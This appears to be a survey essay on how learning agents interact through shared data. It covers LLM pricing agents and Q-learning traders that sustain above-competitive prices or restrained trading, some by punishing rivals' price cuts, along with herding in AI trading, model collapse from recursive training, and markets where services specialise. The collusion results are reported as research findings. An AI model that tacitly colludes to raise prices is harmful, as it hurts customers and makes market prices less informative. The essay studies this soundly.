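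Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that profit was the main goal. The other encouraged bolder experiments and added that charging less than the competitor usually brings more sales. Prices ended above the Nash level with both. They averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods with the version that mentioned lower prices. They were substantially higher with the version that repeated the profit goal, and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price.

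Sellers using the same model didn't always charge the same price. When Fish and colleagues gave each seller a different version of the instructions, the seller whose instructions stressed profit charged more than its rival but earned less.

The agents' notes help explain the high prices. Fish and colleagues went back to early periods of the finished runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights, and asked for a new price. The new prices were 0.039 higher on average. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered prices by 0.038. Each change is about 5% of the gap between cost and the monopoly price. The notes therefore affect prices, but these sentences account for only a small part of the increase.

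In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that stressed profit. Across 21 runs, the average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. Profits were a little under halfway from the Nash level to the monopoly level.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found a similar result with DeepSeek-R1. Two agents with long-term goals charged about 22% more than the competitive price, while two with short-term goals charged roughly that price. The increase was 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five.

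Having four sellers doesn't always prevent high prices, however. Lee's markets had a Nash price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. Lee used the cheapest version of each model with as little reasoning as the provider allowed, and ran 20 markets of 200 periods for each. When all four sellers used the same model, the averages were:

| Model | First price | Price over the last 50 periods | Profit gain |
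|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.50 | 1.91 | 79% |
| Gemini | 3.00 | 2.29 | 72% |
| DeepSeek | 2.74 | 1.51 | 24% |
| GPT | 1.87 | 2.62 | −15% |

As before, a profit gain of 0% means the agents earned the Nash profit, and 100% means they earned the monopoly profit. The GPT agents' gain is negative mainly because they charged too much. In 14 of their 20 markets, prices drifted up to a range of 2.8 to 3.2, where many customers buy nothing.

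Sellers that start at the same price can stay there even when it hurts them. In 4 of the 20 Gemini markets, all the agents stayed at their opening price of 3.00. Each earned less than half the Nash profit, although the agents described the situation in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. An observer who looked only at how closely the prices matched might mistake this for successful collusion.

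How a seller uses a model also affects prices. In the winner-takes-all market of *How language model agents reshape price competition*, agents that were given the full history of both sellers' prices and chose one price each period could keep prices high. Agents that were given summaries of their own profits and occasionally set probabilities for a range of prices moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. A seller could therefore change the outcome by giving the same model different information.

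Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that agents will come close to a Nash equilibrium without retraining if they learn to predict their rivals from past play and eventually respond well to those predictions. The proof also requires that the agents don't rule out their rivals' actual strategies from the start. But this is an equilibrium of the whole repeated game, so it can include high prices that sellers maintain because they expect a price cut to start a price war. Kang also shows that agents who look only one period ahead instead approach an equilibrium of the single-period game, which in these markets means the Nash price.

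That is consistent with the low prices of Keppo and colleagues' short-term agents, but it may be hard to produce such behaviour with a mild instruction. When Fish and colleagues told their GPT-4 agents that earlier profits were preferable to later ones, the average price was 1.685, and without that instruction it was 1.689.

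## Trading agents that learn from the same price history

Shi and Hollifield (2025), in *Market-Dependent Communication in Multi-Agent Alpha Generation*, gave stock portfolios to teams of five agents, all based on the language model GPT-4o-mini. Each month from January 2024 to September 2025, every agent wrote a formula for scoring ten stocks, for example by ranking them on their price change over the last five days. The formula determined how the agent divided its money among the stocks each day. The next month's prompt included the agent's old formula and its results. The model itself stayed the same.

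Shi and Hollifield compared five ways of sharing information in three groups of stocks, with 30 runs of each combination, or 450 in all. They measured similarity by the average correlation between pairs of agents' allocations. In the last month, the correlations were:

| What the agents shared | Technology | General | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Rankings | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
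| Cooperative discussion | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Cooperative discussion and rankings | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Competitive discussion, rankings and the top three formulas | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

In the first month, the correlation between the isolated agents was only 0.185 in technology stocks, 0.168 in general stocks and −0.100 in finance stocks. By the end, they were about as similar as agents that could read one another's best formulas.

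The increases for the teams that held discussions are less certain, because their nine starting correlations are identical to the scores Shi and Hollifield give elsewhere for the quality of the first month's conversations. One set is probably a copying error. The isolated agents' figures don't have this problem.

Similar correlations didn't mean similar returns. In technology stocks, the isolated agents earned 95% over the 21 months, while the competitive teams earned 117%.

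### Why the isolated agents converged

The agents traded on recorded prices that their orders could not move, so the experiment is already the fixed-record half of a replay test. Market feedback can't explain any of the convergence. The remaining possible causes are things the isolated agents had in common, including their base model, their data and the reward for high returns.

Sharing a base model wasn't enough to make the agents choose similar portfolios, since their first allocations had little in common. It may still have led them to react to their results in similar ways. Testing a team of agents based on different models would help show how much the shared model mattered.

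Some of the increase may come from the market rather than the formulas. Suppose one agent buys the stocks that rose most in the past week and another buys those that rose most in the past month. If the same stocks keep rising, the two agents hold nearly the same portfolio. If the month's biggest gainers fell in the past week, the portfolios can be very different. Because the comparison uses only the first and last months, the correlation could have risen without any agent changing its formula. Running the first month's formulas on the last month's prices would show how much of the increase came from the market.

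Shi and Hollifield attribute the convergence to common data, a common library of functions and the monthly reallocation of capital, which they say rewards similar signals. The role of reallocation is doubtful. Doubling an agent's capital doubles all its positions but leaves its correlation with other agents unchanged. Reallocation could raise the correlation only by leading agents to change their formulas, but the prompt template for past results lists an agent's returns and risk, not its capital. An isolated agent would probably have reacted to its results in the same way without reallocation. All five arrangements included reallocation, so the experiment can't isolate its effect.

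Moving capital to winners can still make a fund's money more concentrated. Suppose two of five agents hold portfolio X, three hold portfolio Y, and all have equal capital. Two dollars picked at random are in the same portfolio 52% of the time. If good results raise the X agents' share of the capital from 40% to 80%, that figure rises to 68%, although no agent has changed its strategy. In a live market, the extra money might also push up the prices of the stocks in X, which would improve X's record further. This can't happen in a test on recorded prices, because the agents' trades don't change them.

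### When trades change the training data

In Shimao's model, trades affect the prices from which investors later learn. Investors trade an asset that pays out in the next period. They all have the same public record of prices, payouts and economic indicators, and each also has a private clue, such as a supplier's report of strong orders. Then a group with 55% of the investors switches from an algorithm that uses only the latest indicators to one that also uses the public records of the previous three periods. The other 45% keep the old algorithm.

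The analysis has three stages:

1. At first deployment, the new algorithm trades for the first time, having learned from the old market.
2. With frozen policies, nobody retrains, but the new prices enter the histories that the algorithms read, so their forecasts and orders change.
3. With retraining, all investors refit their algorithms to the changed market.

The precision of new information measures how clearly prices reveal investors' private clues despite random trading. It equals the square of investors' average response to their clues, divided by the variance of the random trading. The average response is how many more units investors hold when their clues are 1 higher. It starts at about 1.41, which gives the precision of 2.47 mentioned earlier. Precision stays at 2.26 while policies are frozen, because the algorithms' responses to private clues are then fixed. Only first deployment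 and retraining lower it.

Precision falls at first deployment because the new algorithm can already infer from the public record much of what a clue would add. The clue's weight in upgraded investors' forecasts drops from 0.197 to 0.125. Better forecasts also make these investors more confident, which encourages larger positions, but this offsets only part of the drop, so their holdings respond to a clue by 0.42 units instead of 0.53.

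These numbers imply that some of the investors become more alike, although Shimao doesn't measure their similarity. Two investors in the same group with the same algorithm see the same public record and the same price, so they hold different amounts only because their clues differ. For the upgraded investors, a given difference in clues produces a difference in holdings about a fifth smaller than before. The reduction appears at first deployment, so it comes from the algorithm they share and not from the loop.

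Retraining has a similar effect on investors who never upgraded. Shimao calculates the precision when only some of the investors retrain:

| Who retrains | Precision |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.26 |
| Only those who upgraded | 2.27 |
| Only those who did not upgrade | 1.99 |
| Everyone | 2.07 |

When only the investors who did not upgrade retrain, the figures imply that their response to clues falls from about 2.49 to 2.31, so their holdings become about 7% closer together for the same difference in clues. This increase in similarity comes from the loop, since their algorithm has the same capacity as before and only the market data have changed. They probably rely less on their own clues because prices now contain some of the upgraded investors' analysis. In the same market, a price adds about 36% more information for someone with the simple algorithm after everyone retrains.

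In the model, investors who don't upgrade have much more accurate clues than those who do, and account for about four-fifths of the market's total response to private information. If their clues were less accurate, the effect of their retraining would be smaller.

An experiment with language models is consistent with the first part of this mechanism. Shimao gave GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol the same financial information about a company, then changed a hypothetical private estimate of its earnings. Across 50 cases that included past market returns, GPT-6.1 Sol's forecast moved about 6% less than GPT-5.2's.

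### Whether everyone upgrades, and whether the models settle

The benefit of upgrading falls as more investors upgrade, because prices already reveal part of the analysis. For an investor in the group that keeps the old algorithm, the upgrade is worth 0.0233 in the model's monetary units when nobody else has it, but 0.0102 once everyone in the larger group has upgraded and all investors have retrained. If the upgrade cost 0.015, this investor would buy it in the first case but not the second. The falling benefit could therefore keep some investors from adopting the same algorithm as the rest, even though they all learn from the same prices. In a separate market with trained neural networks, the benefit fell by 44%.

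Shimao also retrained the neural networks for 12 rounds to see whether they would settle, meaning that the precision and the investors' responses to their clues each changed by less than 0.5% in each of the last three rounds. None of nine runs settled when each round used fresh random data. All three runs settled when each round reused the same random market shocks, with prices recalculated from the new trades.

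This suggests that differences between training samples kept the models changing, unlike the chaotic retraining described earlier, which came from overshooting. Between rounds 6 and 12, the average change in precision was under 0.5%, so the market as a whole looked almost settled while individual trading rules kept changing. Twelve rounds are too few to show whether this drift would eventually stop.

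### Traders that learn to hold back

Informed traders can also raise their joint profit by trading less. Suppose two traders know that an asset is worth 12 more than its usual price, and each unit they buy raises the price by 1. In the Nash outcome, each buys 4 units, the price rises by 8, and each earns 4 per unit, or 16 in total. If each buys only 3, the price rises by 6 and each earns 18. If one of them then buys 4.5 instead, it earns about 20.3 and the other's profit falls to 13.5.

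Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulate this situation with Q-learning traders in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Each trader sees the asset's current value and last period's value and price, but not the other traders' orders. The market also includes noise traders, who place random orders, and investors who buy when the price is low and sell when it is high without following news about the asset. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the Q-learning traders' and noise traders' orders.

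The trading programs learn to hold back in two ways. One appears when there is little noise and many investors ignore news. An unusually large price movement usually means that someone traded heavily, and the programs learn to punish it by trading heavily themselves in the next period. With two programs, profits are about 10% above the Nash level.

To test this, Dou and colleagues added unexpected random orders of different sizes. The traders ignored the smallest, but the three larger ones all led to similar bursts of heavy trading, even though no trader had caused the price movement. When the researchers removed last period's price from what the traders could see, the extra profit disappeared, so this form of muted trading requires the price history that the traders share.

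When noise is high, or few investors ignore the news, the traders trade cautiously because of a learning bias. In the example above, suppose one trader buys 4.5 units while the other buys 3. The larger order loses 2.25 if noise traders also buy 5 units, and earns 42.75 if they sell 5. After an unlucky loss, a program lowers its score for the large order and seldom tries it again, so the score stays too low. A lucky gain makes the score too high, but the program then repeats the order and soon corrects it. This bias lowers the scores of large orders more than those of small ones, because noise has a bigger effect on the profits of large orders.

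When many investors ignore news, the extra profit is highest when noise is very low or very high. At low noise, forcing one trader to buy more in one period leads both to trade heavily in the next period. At high noise, the other trader doesn't react.

These two mechanisms would give different results in a replay test. A trader can't learn to avoid punishment from a fixed record, just as the sellers that punished price cuts couldn't. It could still learn the bias, which requires only noisy profits and a program that avoids orders with low scores. Traders with this bias resemble each other mainly because they learn by the same method under the same conditions. They all profit from the bias, though, because each one's restraint leaves a better price for the others.

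### A retest, and a dispute over the word "collusion"

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, found the same learning bias in a similar market. Their Q-learning traders moved 86% of the way from the Nash level of trading to the cartel level. When the researchers forced one trader to trade more, the other didn't respond, and the first gained 23% of a period's Nash profit. Traders programmed to value only the current period's profit traded even less, so the threat of later punishment can't explain the bias. It disappeared when the traders also updated the scores of orders they hadn't tried, a method that Tran and Yu credit to Asker and colleagues.

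When noise was low, Tran and Yu found only a weak response, and trading more was still profitable. This is consistent with the earlier result, because Dou and colleagues found price-triggered punishment only where investors who ignore news are common, and Tran and Yu's market has none.

Language-model traders don't necessarily hold back for either reason. GPT-5.5, without any special training, traded at about the Nash level. A much smaller model, trained by reinforcement learning against copies of itself, learned to order a quantity equal to the asset value stated in its prompt. In one market it earned as much this way as a cartel would, but it did the same even when it traded alone.

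In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to calling such results collusion when there is no agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues use the word for any outcome in which traders earn more than the Nash profit by holding back, even though each could gain for a period by trading more. They acknowledge that the learning bias may not count as collusion under the definition of Calvano and colleagues, which requires punishment. In Dou and colleagues' simulations, prices become less informative as traders hold back more, whichever mechanism causes it.

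These traders learn slowly, and their strategies took between 20 million and 50 billion simulated periods to stop changing. At one trade per second during US market hours, even 20 million periods would take more than three years. Dou and colleagues reply that firms already train trading programs in simulated markets before using them with real money. The outcome after deployment then depends partly on how closely the simulation resembles the real market and the other programs in it.

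### Measurements and warnings about herding

In finance, herding usually means that many traders buy or sell the same thing at the same time. Rogelberg (2025), in *'Artificial stupidity' made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised*, cites Michael Clements of the US Government Accountability Office, who warns that many AI models learn from the same data and that herding could result if only a few companies provide them. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, gave a similar warning in 2024. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that markets can cope with unsophisticated traders when their errors are independent, but perhaps not when traders share a model and its errors.

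These are arguments about what could happen, not measurements of what AI traders have done. The simulations by Dou and colleagues don't confirm them either, because the simulated traders all placed small orders, while the arguments are about traders that all rush to buy or sell.

Shi and Hollifield's correlations come closer to measuring herding, but they come from small teams of agents running one model and choosing among ten stocks at recorded prices. Shimao uses real market data, covering 58,807 quarterly company results. Adding current market information, such as the share price, reduced the forecast error of a simple statistical model by 0.60% and that of a richer one by 0.14%. These reductions measure how much market information helps different forecasters, but not whether investors place the same trades.

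Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, ran 1,772 experimental markets in which language models traded on private information, and measured how accurate the final prices were. In another 1,728 markets, the agents first received a summary of what had worked in the earlier ones. This shared summary didn't make prices more accurate, and the experiment didn't test whether it made the agents trade alike.

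Goldstein (2026), one of Dou's co-authors, writes in slides for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum that empirical analysis is "not readily available given data limitations", and proposes experiments with trading algorithms instead. To measure herding by real AI traders, researchers would need to know which orders came from AI systems and preferably which models produced them. Good news leads both people and programs to buy, so similar orders alone would not be enough to show herding. A better test would track how similarly pairs of firms traded before and after they adopted the same model, and compare them over the same days with pairs that adopted different models.

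## Generative models trained on a shared pool of outputs

Developers of language models also share a record, because they train their models on the same web. People use several companies' models to write articles, reviews and product pages. Developers later collect these pages and train new models on them. People then publish what the new models write.

*What happens when generative AI models train recursively* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) compares the training sources that developers have disclosed. GPT, Llama, PaLM and other models drew on overlapping collections, such as the web archive Common Crawl, Wikipedia and sets of books. Since 2023, developers have mostly stopped publishing these details, so the current overlap is harder to measure.

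Generated text is spread unevenly across the web. According to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), about four-fifths of the increase in pages with AI-written or AI-edited text comes from sites with few links to well-connected sites. So a developer who favours well-connected sites will probably collect less generated text than the web-wide average suggests.

A pricing program looks for whatever earned the most in its market, while a language model trained on a shared pool of outputs learns to reproduce the text it sees. Unless developers filter that text, later models learn its mistakes and habits of style as readily as its good writing.

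### How rare cases disappear

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety that results when developers repeatedly train a generative model on generated data. Suppose a model writes 100 product descriptions, and each has a 1% chance of mentioning repairs. The developer discards all older data and trains the next model to match the frequencies in these 100 texts. The chance that none of the texts mentions repairs is 37%, and in that case no later model will mention repairs either.

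If two descriptions happen to mention repairs, the next model mentions them 2% of the time. On average, the topic's share drifts neither up nor down, but once it reaches zero it stays there. After five rounds, the topic has disappeared in nearly three-quarters of cases. In the long run, it has a 99% chance of disappearing and a 1% chance of appearing in every description.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the first widely known demonstration of model collapse. They regard sampling error as the main cause. Models that are too simple to represent the data, and training methods that don't find the best fit, can also contribute.

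Their main experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and Wikipedia articles. The first model trained on the real articles, and each later model trained on its predecessor's continuations of passages from them. The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting real text. Training on the real articles lowered it from 115 to 34, but it rose again in later generations. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the deterioration was minor. Without the original data, a prompt about medieval church towers led the ninth generation to list jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

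The models generated text by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random. This probably made rare phrasings disappear faster.

### Keeping the real data

In the product example, the developer throws away the real data after the first round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping all the data, real and generated, and adding a new batch each round. For linear regression, they derived the error exactly. If the first model's squared error is 1, later errors are:

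| Model number | Each batch replaces the last | Batches accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

When data accumulate, batch number i makes up 1/i of the data when it arrives. Its random noise moves the fit only 1/i as far as it would if the model were trained on that batch alone, so it adds only 1/i² as much to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays below about 1.64 times that of the first model. This holds even at the hundredth model, when real data make up only 1% of the pool. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result beyond linear regression.

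If the developer replaces the whole pool each round with an equally large one from the latest model, the error still grows without limit, though slowly, so the benefit doesn't come only from having more data.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models on children's stories. Replacing the original stories with model outputs made the models worse, while adding the outputs to the originals kept the error level or reduced it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" data were model outputs, though they came from outside the training loop. In models that generate faces, the error rose slowly even when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared. Models can therefore lose rare cases even when the original data are kept.

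Hardt proves that if a fixed share of each round's training text is fresh and real, a language model's word probabilities approach those of the real text at a geometric rate. Developers who use the same real source therefore end up with similar models, wherever those models started. The proof assumes unlimited data, which rules out the sampling error that removed repairs from the product descriptions.

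Other errors can remain even with fresh data. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) studies diffusion models, which are common in image generation, and mixes new real samples into every round of training. Truncation, an approximation in the generating process, is still enough to make the models drift progressively away from the real data.

### What counts as collapse

Researchers disagree about how serious collapse is partly because they use the word differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Under one, any increase in error compared with training on real data counts as collapse, while under another the error has to grow without limit. Others concern lost variety, missing rare cases or invented content. The accumulating models in the table above collapse under the first definition, since their error rises by up to 64%,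 but not under the second.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concludes that collapse generally persists in a mixture of real and generated data unless the generated share shrinks towards zero. This is compatible with the findings of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who ask whether the error stays bounded over many rounds. *Strong Model Collapse* instead compares a mixture with the same amount of purely real data. Training on a mixture can produce a larger error than training on real data without that error growing indefinitely.

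*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still states that even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse and that recovery is then nearly impossible, although it also lists accumulating real data among the remedies. Schaeffer and colleagues consider a catastrophic decline unlikely because developers keep their old data, add more and filter it better. They expect some rare cases to be lost, but can't say how many or how quickly.

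In a simple model like the product example, the expected time until only one kind of text remains is proportional to the amount of data times a measure of its initial variety. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that, with as much text as the web contains, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of a total collapse. Rare cases can disappear much sooner. A topic expected to appear once in the pool has a 37% chance of vanishing in the next round, whether the pool holds a hundred texts or a billion.

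### Losing variety and becoming alike

Collapse happens within one model, so several models can each collapse without becoming alike. Suppose two developers each start with a model that writes half its descriptions formally and half casually, and each trains only on its own model's output. Both models eventually write in a single style, but there is a 50% chance that their styles differ. If both developers instead train on the pooled outputs, their models learn the same frequencies every round and end up with the same style.

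Models can also become alike while each one's output becomes more varied. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies models that have different real data and also train on each other's output. In a small version of this set-up, two models generate numbers from a bell curve. One has real data centred on 0 and the other on 10, both with a standard deviation of 1. Each gives half its training weight to its own real data and a quarter to each model's output. They settle at averages of 2.5 and 7.5, so the gap halves, but each model's standard deviation rises to about 4.4 because it also learns from the other's output. If each trained only on its own real data and its own output, the averages would stay at 0 and 10.

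Who learns from whom also determines which models deteriorate. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent the models as a network in which a stable source is either natural data or a model that never changes. A model that trains only on its own output collapses because it has no connection to a stable source. Any other model that keeps learning from it collapses too, even one that also has a stable source. But a model with no real data of its own can avoid collapse if the data of every model it learns from traces back to a stable source. Hodel and West (2025) show in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* that how developers divide the original data among models also matters.

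### Public, private and generated data

Vu and colleagues model developers who each combine three kinds of data:

- Public data are real and available to everyone, such as an old web archive.
- Private data are real and available to one developer, such as a purchased set of maths problems.
- Generated data come from all the developers' latest models and are available to everyone.

Each update gives generated data a weight of α, private data (1 − α)β and public data (1 − α)(1 − β). Vu and colleagues' text describes β as the public share, but their formulas and experiments use it for the private share, as this paragraph does. With α and β both at 0.5, an update with 12,500 examples would use about 3,125 private, 3,125 public and 6,250 generated ones. With three developers, about 2,083 of the generated examples would come from each model.

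The developers in the theory fit linear regressions. Their estimates then follow the rule

new estimates = P × estimates from the real data + Q × previous estimates + noise,

where P and Q are matrices that depend on α, β and the subjects each data set covers. If the spectral radius of Q is below one, the influence of the first models fades and the random errors stay bounded. If all the real data also follow the same true relationship, every developer's estimate is correct on average in the long run. With α at 1, developers no longer use real data after the first round, and the random errors keep growing.

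Under this rule, developers can learn from each other's private data without seeing them. Suppose the correct answer to a history question is 10. Developer A has private data that give this answer. Developer B has no history data and starts from 0, and the public data don't cover history. If α is 0.5, β is 1 and there is no noise, A's new answer is halfway between 10 and the average answer in the generated pool. B has nothing else to learn from, so it adopts the pool's average.

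| Round | A's answer | B's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 7.2 |
| Long run | 10 | 10 |

B gains knowledge it lacked, and the two developers become alike for the same reason. A gets worse for a while because it also learns from B's mistakes. If α were 1, both would answer 5 from the first round on, and A's correct data would no longer have any influence.

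In a replay test, if the developers froze the pool after the first models had filled it, A would stay at 7.5 and B at 5. Sharing outputs once therefore reduces the gap from 10 to 2.5. Only the loop removes the rest and brings both developers to the correct answer.

### Experiments with language models

To test the theory, Vu and colleagues trained three copies of OPT-350m, another small model from Meta, each on its own private data: school and college science questions, primary-school maths problems, or primary-school science questions. The public data was a collection of books. They tried values of 0, 0.5 and 1 for both α and β, and updated the models for 15 generations.

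Each model's loss was measured on all three subjects; a lower loss means better predictions of the correct answers. Without generated data, a model had a loss of about 3 on another model's subject, compared with about 2 for the specialist. With α at 0.5, the non-specialist's loss fell to about 2. This happened at every value of β, and the models' losses became similar on the other subjects too. When the models used private data, the two science models also helped each other, because their subjects overlap.

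Vu and colleagues found that the models learned subjects their own data didn't cover, but this benefit came with a drawback, as their performance became more alike. Two models with the same loss can still give different answers, so the experiment doesn't show that their writing became alike. The models also started as copies of one another. Because the researchers prompted each one with questions from its own private data, the generated pool covered every subject, which a collection of ordinary web pages might not do. The experiment had no frozen pool for comparison, so the effect of the loop is unknown.

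In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, Liu and Han (2026) examined the text itself, using eight models from six organisations. In each of five generations, the models wrote a new pool of 2,100 texts. Each model then restarted from its original weights and trained on the whole pool, so only the text carried changes from one generation to the next.

When all eight models contributed equally to the shared pool, their use of common words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words. Their texts often ended in chains of loosely related words, but no model began to repeat itself. The models' styles changed in nearly the same direction, but it is less clear that they became more alike. Liu and Han measured the distance between the models' texts with two encoders, programs that turn a text into a list of numbers. The average distance fell from 101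 to 21 with one encoder but stayed roughly constant with the other.

Liu and Han also let one model, Phi-2, write up to 90% of the pool. The other models ended up no closer to Phi-2's writing than they did with equal shares. At 90%, the main effect was to slow the change in style. After five generations, the models were about two and a half generations behind. Human text also slowed the change. When Phi-2 wrote half of the generated text, the models were 0.7 generations behind if human writing filled a quarter of the pool, and 1.7 behind if it filled half.

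## Conditions under which learners grow apart

Most of the agents described so far learned from similar data or gained by making similar choices. Agents in the same market can grow apart if they learn from different data or if an action benefits them less when rivals choose it too. For example, two services can compete for the same people but get their data from different people. Neither condition holds for learners that all predict one outcome, like the hedge funds that ended up with identical models.

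### Users who choose their service

An example with two groups of listeners and two music services illustrates Dean and colleagues' result about users who sort themselves between services. Suppose half of all listeners like slow music (taste 0) and half like fast music (taste 10). Each service has one setting and retrains by moving it to the average taste of its current audience. Loss is again the squared distance between taste and setting.

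Two groups of listeners, the slow group and the fast group, divide their time between services A and B. After each round, each group multiplies the share of time it gives each service by exp(−0.05 × loss), then rescales the shares to add up to one. At the start, the slow group gives A 51% of its time and the fast group gives it 49%, and both give the rest to B.

| Round | Slow group's time at A | A's setting | B's setting | Average loss |
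|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 4.9 | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| 1 | 53% | 4.7 | 5.3 | 24.9 |
| 2 | 62% | 3.8 | 6.2 | 23.6 |
| 3 | 84% | 1.6 | 8.4 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 99% | 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.6 |

If each service had started with exactly half of each group's time, both would have stayed at 5, so the whole split grew from an imbalance of one percentage point. In a replay test where both services kept retraining on the first round's audience, they would stay at 4.9 and 5.1, which means the feedback loop causes almost all of the final difference.

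The average loss falls when users move to a better service, and again when the services refit to their current users. Dean and colleagues prove that this loss never rises, even if users and services adjust only gradually. The process works like k-means clustering, which alternates between assigning data points to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its points. Like k-means, it can get stuck in a poor arrangement.

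The services grow apart only because the listeners differ. If every listener had a taste of 5, both services would settle at 5, however listeners divided their time. This is the fragile exception to the rule that each group uses one service. In a stable outcome, a group can keep using several services only if each service suits the group perfectly.

More services generally improve the average outcome, but not every group's. In a simulation with 50 groups, Dean and colleagues repeatedly split one service into two and let the market settle after each split. Total loss fell, but some groups got worse predictions than before.

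### Services that cannot learn about other users

The music services had to specialise to serve their listeners well, because no single setting suits both groups. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) studies markets where services specialise even though one model could serve everyone. Each user has a habitual service, chooses it with probability τ, and otherwise chooses whichever service predicts them best. If τ is at least one half, there are markets in which a service's average error over the whole population becomes arbitrarily large, even though a model with a tiny error exists.

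Suppose people watch 2 hours a week for each drama they follow and 3 hours for each comedy. A model with weights of 2 and 3 would predict everyone's viewing correctly. But if a service's users follow only dramas, its data contain no information about the comedy weight. If that weight starts at 0, the service predicts that someone who follows four comedies and no dramas will watch 0 hours a week instead of 12. Comedy fans who compare services go elsewhere, so the service never gets the data it needs to correct the weight.

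Narang and colleagues call this the overspecialisation trap. It mainly hurts a service that wants to attract other people, and users whose interests change. It need not hurt the rest of the existing users, whose viewing the service predicts well.

A service can escape specialisation by consulting rival models. It collects descriptions of people from the whole population, gets predictions about them from one or more rivals, and adds these to its training data. If it queries several rivals about the same person, it uses the median prediction. This works when most rivals predict well for everyone, or when the service knows of one that does. It can also work when every rival has specialised, if the service knows which one each person habitually uses and queries that one.

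Narang and colleagues tested the last method with five simulated services that predict whether people in Alabama census data have a job. Without consulting rivals, one service was right about 60% of the time across the whole population. Giving substantial weight to rivals' answers raised its accuracy to about 78%, roughly one percentage point below that of a model trained on everyone's data. In a related test, about 50 answers were enough to reach 78%.

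Consulting rivals probably also makes the services more alike, because each learns to match its rivals' predictions for people it doesn't serve. In these experiments, the service collected all the answers once, before training began. Narang and colleagues warn that if services kept consulting each other while retraining, they might become unstable in a way that resembles model collapse.

### Choices that pay less when they are crowded

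Agents also have a direct reason to differ when any forecast they all share turns out to be wrong. *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) describes 100 people who decide each week whether to go to a bar called El Farol. They enjoy the evening only if fewer than 60 come, and all of them know the past attendance figures. Suppose 35 people came last week and everyone always expects the previous week's attendance to repeat. All 100 go this week, nobody goes the next, and everyone goes again the week after that.

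In Arthur's simulations, each person gets a random selection of forecasting rules, such as last week's attendance or the average of the last four weeks. Each week, people act on whichever of their own rules has been most accurate. Average attendance settles at 60, with about 60% of the rules in use forecasting less than that and 40% forecasting more. People keep switching rules, but these proportions persist.

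The penalty for crowding preserves differences that Arthur built in at the start. *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents*, a later review, likewise predicts that people who begin with different models will remain different, even though they revise those models using the same attendance history. People with identical rules and no randomness would all make the same choice each week, however bad the results.

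In *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, Challet and Zhang simplified the problem into the minority game. Players choose one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win. Each player has a few randomly drawn strategies, each specifying which side to choose after every possible sequence of recent winning sides. If players remember three rounds, there are 8 possible sequences and 2⁸, or 256, possible strategies.

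According to *Minority Games* (2008), players in this game still herd when there are few possible sequences compared with the number of players, because many players then have the same or similar strategies. When there are many more sequences than players, the players behave almost as if they were choosing at random. With 1,001 players, the two numbers are about equal when players remember ten rounds, which gives 1,024 sequences.

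*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested groups of three or four language-model agents on a small version of the bar problem. An agent gained a point by going when there was enough room or staying away when there wasn't, and lost a point otherwise. Larger models overcrowded the bar in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. If there were three agents and one place, and each agent went at random a third of the time, they would overcrowd the bar in only 26% of rounds.

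I think this comparison is too hard on the models. The random agents go to the bar rarely enough to limit crowding, while the models were told to earn as many points as possible. With three agents and one place, selfish agents who choose at random would each go half the time, because going and staying then earn the same number of points on average. They would overcrowd the bar in half the rounds, which is close to what the smaller models did. The larger models did worse, but their runs also differed from the smaller models' runs in other ways.

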